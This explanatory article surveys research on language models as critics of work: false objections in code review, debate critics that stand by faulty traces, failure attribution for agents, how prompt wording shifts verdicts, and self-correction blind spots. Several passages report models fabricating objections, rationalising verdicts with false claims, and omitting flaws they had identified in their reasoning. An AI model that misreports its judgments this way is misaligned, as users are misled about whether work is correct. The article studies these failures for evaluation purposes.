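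| Kind of objection | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The function does not add up the prices properly. |
| Requirement nobody stated | 14.1% | The function should reject negative prices. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The loop stops before the last price. |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | The function should return the average price. |

Complaints about speed, style and rounding were rare. Most of the models' criticisms were that the programs did the wrong thing. These are more worrying than complaints about style because a developer can't safely ignore them.

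The last three kinds are fairly easy to check. A developer can look for the supposed requirement in the task description, or run the program on a short list and see whether it skips the last price. The largest group is harder to check. These explanations were broad claims that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an input on which the program would fail. A developer has to work through the whole program to find that it is correct.

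The count may understate how fair some of these objections are. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a requirement can allow several readings and that the reference program follows only one. A critic that follows another reading will then seem to have invented an error.

Ambiguous requirements are also common in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used models to audit the tasks and flagged at least one problem in 57% of them, most often a requirement with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that would naturally mean ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic could reasonably have rejected a nine-entry series, but its objection would have been counted as a false alarm under the answer key.

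### Fabricated objections in debates

For their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more dependable answer keys. These were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A model proposed an answer, and the same model in the role of critic then agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model judged the exchange. The following rates for the critics are calculated from the published results:

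| Critic | Task | False alarms on correct answers | Missed errors in wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grid puzzles | 1% | 22% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Grid puzzles | 3% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% | 67% |

These critics invented far fewer errors than those in Jin and Chen's experiment did. Gemini's false-alarm rate works out to one objection among about 75 correct answers. But the critics missed many real errors. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, approved about half of the wrong answers it reviewed.

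The low false-alarm rates could reflect better models, the instructions for the programming debates, or both. The instructions warned that a critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct, and stated that any reasonable reading of the problem was acceptable. Both instructions would discourage objections, which could lower the false-alarm rate without making the critic better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

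The debates also show how a detailed objection can be false. In one programming problem, Qwen3.5-122B reviewed a correct solution by tracing an example by hand, but left out the step that reduces a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. In its trace, the program never reached the line that calculates the answer, so the critic reported that the output would be −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

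Claude Opus 4.6 made a different mistake as the critic of a proposed answer to a grid puzzle. It worked out the right rule and predicted a row identical to the one in the answer. When it checked the answer, it misread a 6 as a 7 and objected that 7 was not an allowed colour. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic stood by its objection.

Elasky and colleagues found faulty hand-tracing of this kind in 65% to 85% of the false code objections they reviewed. They suggest that invented errors are more common in code because a false trace looks convincing to a reader who does not run the program, while a false rule for a grid puzzle has to fit several worked examples. This is plausible, but no model acted as critic on both kinds of task, so the difference could also come from the models. Claude Opus assigned the labels for this analysis, and no person had checked a sample of them.

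A correct objection can also contain a false claim. One problem asked how many points on a grid someone must block. For an input of 0, the proposed program printed 4, but the right answer was 1. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, identified this input and the right answer but claimed that the program would print 0. Its verdict and counterexample were right, and anyone who ran the program on that input would have found the bug. A claim-by-claim score would still penalize the critique for misstating the output.

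The judge in that debate, the smaller gpt-oss-20B, did worse. It approved the program, citing a special case for 0 that the code did not contain. Explanations of approvals can therefore be as false as explanations of rejections. In 85% to 100% of the wrong approvals that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's own rule or method and checked the answer against that, instead of going back to the problem. Such an approval may include many accurate checks and still miss the error, because none of them tests the wrong assumption.

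The review recorded how the critics reasoned but did not check their objections to wrong answers against labelled faults. The precision figures in the table therefore apply only to the critics' verdicts.

### Explaining why an agent failed

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Explaining why an agent failed usually means finding the action that caused the failure, and that action may come long before anything visibly goes wrong.

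*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' explanations of failures in two simple games. The players were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes, and sometimes slips sideways. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a craft upright between two markers. The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain 47 failures from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander, each from a record of the agent's last moves.

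In one of the Frozen Lake failures, the agent stood directly to the left of a hole, chose to move right and fell in. The explanation "The agent fell into a hole" describes only the symptom, because the cause was the choice to move right. A model that knew the game might wrongly blame the slippery ice, but a slip would have carried the agent up or down.

The Lunar Lander failures are harder to explain because the cause builds up over many steps. In one record, the craft's tilt grew from about 29 to 118 degrees over the last 50 steps, and the craft was still firing its main engine at the end. An explanation has to connect the early tilt with the later crash.

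The models generally identified the main reason for the failure in both games. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.2 was clearly less accurate than either. GPT-5 also graded all the explanations, so its lead could come from a bias toward its own writing. One of the researchers read all the grades and found them mostly reliable, but one person's review is a check for obvious mistakes, not an independent measurement.

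To test whether the models relied on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, the researchers removed the game's name from the prompt and reversed the order of the numbers describing the craft. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less accurate, while DeepSeek-R1's became more accurate. The first two models may have been filling in parts of their explanations from memory of the game. Their explanations also became more concise and scored at least as well on helpfulness, so a reader who judged them by how useful they seemed would not have noticed the loss of accuracy. The differences were modest, and a model might still recognise the game from the pattern of the numbers.

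#### Finding the agent and the step

Finding the cause of a failure is harder when several agents work together. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. In such a system, one agent might plan, another browse the web and another write the answer. Their dataset, Who&When, records which agent caused each failure and at which step it made the mistake.

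Zhang and colleagues define the mistake to look for by asking what would have happened without it. Write τ for the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

In words, the original run failed and the corrected one would have succeeded. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

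Suppose a team of agents has to find how many years passed between the openings of two museums. At step 5, the browsing agent copies the year one museum was founded instead of the year it opened. At step 8, another agent correctly subtracts the two years, and at step 9 a third misspells a museum's name. The wrong answer first appears at step 8, but the decisive mistake is at step 5. The misspelling is not decisive because fixing it would not have corrected the answer.

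Applying the definition takes a lot of work even for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the site had never contained it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to find the mistake in a record of agents' work by naming the agent that made it and the step where it occurred. The models either read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, the best step accuracy was only 8.77%. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were also too inaccurate to be of practical use.

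These models were told that the run had failed and only had to find the cause, but most of the time they could not locate it. Disagreement among the experts might explain some of the errors, but hardly so many. The results date from May 2025 and are not a good estimate for current models, which handle long records of this kind much better.

### A model's account of its own decisions

People also ask models why they made an error. A labelled fault in the work can't confirm the model's explanation, but testers can check the predictions that some explanations imply. If a model attributes its answer to one detail in the request, changing that detail should change the answer.

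Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models from 2024 and 2025 could identify changes to an input that would reverse their own predictions. For example, a model might predict that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has heart disease. When asked to change his details so that it would predict the opposite, it might lower his blood pressure to 110. The researchers then gave the model the altered details in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer, to check whether its prediction changed. They used similar tasks about income and house prices. For each task, they also obtained the model's prediction for every possible combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

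The models could nearly always find a change that reversed their prediction, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When asked how a cheap house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often gave it the maximum area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This reverses the prediction but doesn't show which details mattered or how much.

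When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all three tasks, the models found a smallest working change only 15% of the time. Twenty wordings of the request gave much the same result for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the researchers tried them on.

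The explanations in this study were of ordinary predictions, not mistakes, so the results bear only indirectly on explanations of errors. But explanations of errors often make the same kind of claim. Suppose a model's explanation for a wrong total is that it overlooked a discount. This implies that it would have got the total right had it noticed the discount. A user can test this by giving the model the same problem in a new conversation, with the discount clearly pointed out. If the same wrong total comes back several times, overlooking the discount was probably not the reason. If the answer becomes correct, the explanation is more plausible but still unproven, because pointing out the discount may have helped in some other way.

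## How the wording of the request changes the critique

A user who wants a verdict on the notebook solution, with its wrong divisor in step 2, could send any of these requests:

| Request | What changed |
|---|---|
| Does this solution contain an error? Answer yes or no. | Nothing (starting version) |
| Is there a mistake in this solution? Answer yes or no. | Wording |
| Does this solution contain an error? Answer no or yes. | Order of the answers |
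| Does this solution contain an error? Answer yes or no, explain why, and correct any error. | What the critic must produce |

Paraphrasing the request or reordering the answers doesn't change the critic's task. Asking for an explanation and a correction adds to the task but doesn't change whether the solution contains an error. If it does, the verdict should be "yes" for every version of the request, and any difference between the verdicts is prompt sensitivity.

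### Rewording the question and reordering the answers

Kamoi and colleagues built four versions of their request by combining two wordings with two orders of the possible answers. They told the critic either to detect errors in a response or to evaluate the response and classify it as valid or not valid. Under both wordings, a response was valid only if it followed every instruction, so the definition of an error stayed the same. In all four versions, the critic had to explain its judgment first and then end with one of two set sentences, such as "Therefore, the model response contains an error."

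Critics caught 16.9 percentage points more of the faulty responses when told to detect errors than when told to judge validity, averaged over twelve models and three tasks. Swapping the order of the answers changed recall by 16.0 points under the error wording and by 27.2 points under the validity wording.

The changes varied widely across models and tasks, with standard deviations between 20 and 24 points, so some critics probably changed far more than the average, and others hardly changed or changed in the opposite direction.

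The paper is also inconsistent about which order raised recall. The main text says it was listing "error" first, while an appendix caption says it was listing "no error" first. One result supports the main text. With the error wording and "error" listed first, Mixtral 8x7B caught 90% of the faulty responses in a sample of 50 from the claim-checking task. Its average across all four versions on the full set was 44%, so the four figures total about 177%. If the reverse order had also reached 90%, those two versions alone would total 180%. The reverse order can therefore hardly have done better, at least for this model.

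Precision showed no consistent trend, so catching more faulty responses also meant flagging more correct ones. Suppose a critic reviews 100 responses, 62 of them faulty, and flags 25 faulty and 8 correct ones. A new wording raises its recall by 16 points, so it catches 35 of the 62. If its precision stays at about 75%, it also flags about 12 correct responses instead of 8.

The wording and the order had much less effect on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus than on most of the other models. This consistency is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4 still missed most of the faulty GPT-4 responses on two of the three tasks, and no version of the request came close to fixing this.

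More recent evidence also points towards stability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, tested whether models object to flawed questions, most of which come with pictures. In some, the text contradicts the picture. In others, part of the picture is blurred or the question itself is missing. The researchers took 300 of these and gave them to three models under the original wording, a formal academic rewording, and a version cut down to a short instruction. The table shows how often each model pointed out the flaw:

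| Model | Original | Formal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.7% | 31.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.3% | 20.0% | 19.7% |

No rate moved by more than 2.7 points from the original, and a combined score for detection, diagnosis and remedy moved by at most 2.9 points out of 100. With this many items, Qwen's 55.3% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 61%, so shifts of this size could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the wording.

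This test has several limitations. The researchers forbade any hint that the question might be flawed, so the wordings differed only in style. None of them changed the question from "find the errors" to "is this valid?", the change that affected the critics in Kamoi and colleagues' study. All 300 questions were flawed, so the test could not detect a change in false alarms. An unchanged total can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Qwen caught 166 flaws under both the original and the formal wording, but these may not have been the same flaws.

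The two studies are therefore compatible. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, or a change of style may matter less than a change in what the critic has to look for. Someone would have to give the same recent models both kinds of paraphrase to find out.

### Asking for reasons and a fix

Jin and Chen kept the question the same and changed what the model had to produce. Their shortest request asked whether a program met its requirement and allowed only a yes or a no. A longer one also asked for a brief reason, whatever the verdict. The fullest asked for a verdict first and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results for HumanEval, which has 164 correct and 164 buggy programs:

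| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix | Missed errors: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
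| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude started with the same false-alarm rates, but the fullest request raised GPT-4o's by 47 points and Claude's by only 10. Asking only for reasons raised false alarms for GPT-4o and Llama on all three collections of programs, but lowered them for Mistral on all three. The fullest request produced more false alarms than the request for reasons on all three collections for every model except Llama.

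Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Jin and Chen report the fullest request's results again as the starting point for another experiment, and the HumanEval figures don't match. The second time, the false-alarm rate is 46.0% instead of 36.0% for Claude, 25.0% instead of 34.1% for Gemini, and 70.7% instead of 73.2% for GPT-4o. With the second set of figures, Gemini's increase over the verdict-only request disappears, but GPT-4o's is still large.

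With that increase, GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs on HumanEval but caught only four more buggy ones. On MBPP, its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while its missed errors fell from 19 to almost none.

#### A lower bar or a better eye

The d′ and c formulas show what kind of change this was. With only a verdict to give, GPT-4o rejected 160 of the 164 buggy programs and 43 of the 164 correct ones. Under the fullest request, it rejected all 164 buggy programs and 120 correct ones. The usual correction for a rate of 100% adds half a case to each cell of the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, so each rate becomes (count + 0.5) ÷ 165:

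| Request | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 160.5 ÷ 165 = 97.3% | 43.5 ÷ 165 = 26.4% | 1.92 + 0.63 = 2.55 | −½(1.92 − 0.63) = −0.65 |
| With reasons and fix | 164.5 ÷ 165 = 99.7% | 120.5 ÷ 165 = 73.0% | 2.74 − 0.61 = 2.13 | −½(2.74 + 0.61) = −1.68 |

The criterion (c) shifted substantially towards reporting errors, and discrimination (d′) did not improve. The fall in d′ from about 2.6 to 2.1 depends heavily on how we treat four missed bugs, so it is not good evidence that discrimination got worse. The change in c is much more reliable because it depends mostly on 77 correct programs.

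By the same calculation, Claude's d′ is about 2.6 when it is asked only for a verdict and 2.7 with the fullest request, but it becomes more ready to object, with c falling from −0.65 to −1.0. Asking Mistral for reasons alone made it less ready to object, and its c rose from about −0.56 to −0.28.

If a request mainly moves the threshold, a user can choose it according to which mistake is worse. Jin and Chen suggest that a strict request may suit work where accepting a bug is intolerable. But half of their programs were buggy, and precision falls when bugs are rarer. If ten of 100 programs were buggy, GPT-4o's rates would give a precision of about 29% when the request asks only for a verdict and 13% with the fullest request, where a developer would have to read about 66 false objections to find ten real bugs.

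#### Why a longer request could change the verdict

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if the models kept to the order they were given, they wrote the verdict before the explanation and the fix. Writing the explanation therefore couldn't have led them to find a fault, and any effect on the verdict had to come from the request itself.

The wording of a request may suggest that something is wrong. When a prompt asks whether a program is correct and, if not, for an explanation of the fault and a corrected program, the last two steps apply only if the model answers "no". People who make such requests usually have a program that doesn't work, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to expect one.

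This explanation can't fully account for GPT-4o's behaviour, because that model's false alarms still more than doubled when it had to give reasons for either verdict. It fits Mistral better, since Mistral objected less under the same request and more when only a rejection led to further work.

Jin and Chen also raise the possibility that a longer request signals a stricter standard, such as good style or speed. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since complaints about such things were rare among the false alarms.

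The role the request gives the model could also have contributed. The fullest version addresses the model as a senior software engineer who specialises in code review, and the paper doesn't show whether the shorter versions did the same. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that they used only one wording for each kind of request. Separating the effect of asking for a fix from the effect of the particular wording would require testing several paraphrases of each request.

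The longer request also changed how well the explanations supported the verdicts. Jin and Chen counted explanations that contradicted their verdict or were too unclear to support it. On MBPP, the count rose from 60 to 89 for Claude when they added the fix, but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini. Most of Gemini's contradictions were approvals whose explanation reported a fault, so its count may have fallen partly because the fullest request asked for an explanation only after a rejection.

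These counts don't measure whether the explanations were true. Jin and Chen compared explanations with the labelled bugs only under the fullest request, so we can't tell from their results whether asking for a fix makes a model better or worse at naming the cause.

### Putting the verdict or the critique first

The parts of a critic's answer can be reordered without adding or removing anything. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. The critics decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. One criterion might be that the answer mentions a drug's side effects.

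The critics were two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. Each judged answers from two other models in two subjects, for a total of eight settings. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, not with people.

Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. It also made the critics more lenient than putting the critique first. They raised fewer false alarms about criteria that an answer met, but failed to object to more of the criteria it didn't meet.

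Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak critic can write an inaccurate critique and then reach a wrong verdict because of it. Putting the verdict first prevents this, but then the critique can't inform the verdict. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the critique is. Order may matter less if the model reasons at length before writing either part.

In seven of the eight settings, another model's critique supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. This is a limited advantage, because a critique written after the verdict only has to justify a decision the model has already made, and it can do that with false claims. When the critique comes first and contradicts the verdict, the contradiction at least warns the reader that something is wrong.

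Zhang and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 10. This lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in all four settings and raised Qwen's in three of four. In seven of the eight settings, the critiques supported the scores less often than they had supported the yes-or-no verdicts. Scores looked more stable than verdicts when the researchers repeated a request, but the measure gave scores partial credit for near matches. A change from 7 to 8 counted as 90% agreement, while a change from yes to no counted as 0%.

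Asking several questions in one request was more clearly harmful. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings when the critic had to judge an answer against all its criteria at once instead of one per request. The smaller critic also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. A user who sends a long checklist in one message may therefore get a different verdict on an item depending on its position.

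### Requests that assume a fault, or never mention one

A model asked to "name exactly three flaws in this solution" cannot both comply and approve the work. The notebook solution has one fault, so a model that complies must add at least two false or trivial ones, and at most a third of its objections can identify the real error. The corrected solution has no real error to name. A model that complies on every test item flags correct and flawed solutions alike, so its d′ is zero however well it could otherwise detect errors.

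The number of errors requested can also be too small. If a long report contains five serious errors and the critic stops at three, the user may take the list to be complete. Asking the model to "list any errors, or say that there are none" avoids both this problem and the risk that the model invents errors to reach the number. A capable model might refuse to invent errors even when asked for a fixed number, but the user would then have to notice that it had not followed the request.

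Milder wording can assume a fault too. In the yogurt example, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with a correct answer, and it reported one. The instruction presupposed an error, though a single example can't show that this caused the false alarm. Ordinary questions such as "What did I get wrong here?" and "Why does this argument fail?" also presuppose an error, because they request an explanation before the critic has judged whether anything is wrong.

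At the other extreme, a user may simply ask a question and expect the model to mention any flaw in it. Li and colleagues tested this with 3,146 flawed questions. The 14 models pointed out the flaw in only 33% of their answers on average.

Part of the problem was that the models didn't report flaws they had already identified. For five models, Li and colleagues also checked the reasoning written before the final answer. On average, the reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28%. For the average model, 46% of the flaws found in the reasoning were missing from the answer. Asking a model to answer a question may make it less likely to challenge the question, just as asking for a fix may make it more likely to find something to repair.

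Li and colleagues also tested how often models object to sound questions, using a separate set of 639 pairs of sound and flawed questions. Qwen3-VL-235B caught 58.8% of the flaws but objected to 18.8% of the sound questions. Gemini 3 Pro caught 38.3% of the flaws and objected to only 1.25% of the sound questions. Qwen may therefore have caught more flaws in the paraphrase test partly because it objects more readily.

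### Measuring sensitivity on a particular task

Published averages can't tell a user how much wording will matter for a new task and a new model. A small test can, given labelled items that include both faulty and correct work:

1. Fix the model version, its settings and the grader.
2. Run the starting request five times without changing it.
3. Write several paraphrases, and have someone confirm that they ask for the same thing.
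4. Make a version with the answers in the opposite order, and versions that ask for a verdict only, for reasons, and for a fix.
5. Run every version on every item, each time in a new conversation.
6. Compare the verdicts item by item, then calculate the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and c for each version.
7. Compare the explanations on faulty items that more than one version rejected.

Model settings can affect a critique more than wording does, so a comparison of wordings needs to keep them fixed. When Li and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of flaws it pointed out rose from 39% to 47%. That is a larger change than any paraphrase produced in the three models they tested.

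The repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary when the request stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compare every pair of five runs, which gives ten comparisons for each item. If four runs reject an item and one accepts it, six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement is 60%. The average agreement over all items is the baseline. If two runs of the same request usually disagree on 4 items out of 100, while two paraphrases disagree on 15, the wording probably caused most of those 15 disagreements. If the paraphrases also disagree on only 4, there is little sign that the wording matters.

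Comparing verdicts item by item also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. For example, a model could flag 50 of 100 items under each of two paraphrases but give different verdicts on 20 of them, if it flags ten items only under the first paraphrase and another ten only under the second.

The tester should also count replies that contain no readable verdict. Kamoi and colleagues searched each reply for set phrases and put replies without them in a separate category. If one wording produces many such replies and has lower recall, the cause may be the format of the answers rather than the critic's judgement.

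The rates then show whether a version changes the critic's threshold or its discrimination. Here are invented results for 50 faulty and 50 correct items, again with half a case added to each cell:

| Version | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40 | 10 | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| With reasons and fix | 46 | 20 | 1.60 | −0.55 |

With the longer request, the model catches six more errors and raises ten more false alarms, with almost the same d′. That request would suit a user who can easily check objections and for whom missing an error would be serious. The shorter one would suit someone who will apply the fixes without checking them. That person could also ask for a verdict first, then request fixes in a separate message only for the work the model rejected.

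A tester can see how many verdicts lie close to the threshold by moving it. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding one instruction to an otherwise unchanged request. The strict version told the critic to count a condition as met only if the answer showed it directly. The permissive version also allowed conditions that the answer as a whole reasonably supported. A verdict that stays the same under both versions is unlikely to depend on small changes in how readily the critic objects, though it can still be wrong.

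Explanations should be compared separately from verdicts because they can change while the verdict stays the same. A critic might identify the divisor in step 2 of the notebook solution as the error under one wording and the subtraction in step 3 under another, and a test of verdicts alone would show no change. For each faulty item that the critic rejects under both wordings, the tester should record whether the two explanations name the same fault and whether each names the labelled fault. If only one of them does, a user who sends a single request can't tell whether the explanation they received is the right one.

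## Choosing the critic and the conversation it works in

Once the request is settled, someone has to decide which model will receive it and what that model will see beforehand. These are the usual choices:

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | It already has the task and the instructions | Its earlier reasoning may lead it to the same conclusion again |
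| The same model, in a new conversation | It reads the work without the reasoning behind it | It has the same gaps in its knowledge, and may not know what the user asked for |
| A different model | It may know something the first model does not | It may be the weaker of the two, or make the same mistake |
| A model trained to check work | It has practised finding errors | Its training may have rewarded right answers and ignored the critiques |

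The rows overlap, because a model with training in checking can also review its own answers, in either kind of conversation.

### The model's own work or someone else's

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't check. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. Chat models receive conversations with hidden markers that label each message as the user's or the model's. Tsui put a wrong answer either in the user's message, after the question, or in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

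The items were 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school arithmetic solutions with planted errors, and 448 mathematical solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured the gap between the two placements as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 97.4% of the arithmetic problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot on those problems was 33%. Fourteen open-weight models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. None of these were reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had small or even negative blind spots.

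The question and the error are identical in both placements, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. But the test doesn't fully isolate authorship, and Tsui limits the claim to the role a text has in the conversation. Moving the error also changes what the model has to do next. The model must start a new reply and respond to the message if the error comes from a user, but it can stop if the error is in its own reply and that reply already ends in an answer.

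An experiment by Silver and colleagues helps to separate authorship from position. They had each model write the first 100 tokens (pieces of words) of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the first model continue. In a second version, all the models continued from openings that one other model had written. The text stood in the model's own reply both times, so only its real author differed. These are the shares of school arithmetic problems that some of the models got right:

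| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

For six of the seven models tested, the real author changed the result by no more than 4.2 points. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, which often failed to start checking itself when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. Together with Tsui's results, this suggests that where an error appears in the conversation matters more to most models than who wrote it.

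The same figures show that models do correct errors in their own reasoning, but in early 2025 only R1 did so reliably. The other six lost an average of 61.6 points when the error was in their own opening.

Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy over the three sets of items rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of R1, the corresponding reasoning model. The models evidently had the ability to correct the errors but needed something to trigger it. However, every item contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

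Neither placement included a request for a critique, so the 64.5% doesn't measure the share of errors that a model misses when a user asks it to check its work. Such a request also makes the model begin a new reply, which removes one of the differences that Tsui's test introduced.

Planted errors may also be easier to correct than natural ones. Tsui took answers in which three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) had made errors and not corrected them, and put these answers in the user's message as if someone else had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Some of the problems were at olympiad level, and many of the failures probably came from missing knowledge.

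#### Self-critique on request

Tang and colleagues tested self-critique on request. Six models solved problems from eight sets of mathematics and science questions. Each model then received its own solution back in a request that called it a student's solution, and had to critique and correct it. This removed most signs of authorship, apart from the style of the writing. The table also shows how the models did with other models' solutions, half of which were right to begin with:

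| Model | Right at first | Right after self-critique | Change | Right after critique of others' work (50% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | 65.6% |

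Only o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, improved its own answers on average, and even that result is shaky because most of the gain came from two of the eight sets. Its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 87.5% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 20.1% to 44.1% on college mathematics. But the other models had scored 87% to 94% and 40% to 46% on these sets at the first attempt, so o1-mini was mostly making up for unusually low first scores. On the other six sets, its accuracy fell by about 2.9 points on average.

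All six models lost accuracy on two of the sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which contain multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects. The accuracy of o1-mini fell from 56.3% to 33.2% on GPQA and from 81.8% to 53.8% on MMLU-STEM. The prompt told the critics to expect a mathematics problem, which may have made the drops larger, but a user could easily make the same mistake by reusing a prompt that worked elsewhere.

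The comparison in the last column unfairly favors using a different model as the critic. Every critic improved other models' solutions, while five of the six made their own worse. But a model's own wrong answers are on questions it has just failed, whereas another model's wrong answers include many on questions the critic could have solved by itself. GPT-4o was right on 94.9% of the school arithmetic problems at first, so self-critique could gain at most 5.1 points there, while half of the other models' solutions it reviewed for such problems needed correcting.

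False alarms did harm in both cases. Critics of other models' work turned many right answers into wrong ones, especially on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where the loss was typically 15 to 30 points.

One reason to use a different model as the critic, provided that it is at least as good at the task, is that it will fail on somewhat different questions, so it will know the answers to some that the first model got wrong. A weaker critic has less of this advantage. A strong model's errors can also be hard to detect. In the early tests by Kamoi and colleagues, GPT-4 caught far fewer errors in GPT-4's responses than in Llama 2's on two of the three tasks. GPT-4 may have been unable to recognize its own kind of mistake, or Llama 2's mistakes may just have been more obvious.

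### A new conversation or the same one

A reviewer in the original conversation sees the instructions, the drafts and the reasons for each decision. These could help it understand the work or make it too ready to accept what it has already decided. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews with and without this history. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, made up of ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed each piece under four conditions, three times each. A program compared the reported faults with the planted ones by position and wording:

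| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with instructions | The original instructions and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, work only | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

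F1 combines precision and recall into one score, averaged here over the pieces of work. The review in a new conversation containing only the work scored highest. The second review in the same conversation was included to test whether this advantage came from the new conversation or simply from reviewing the work again.

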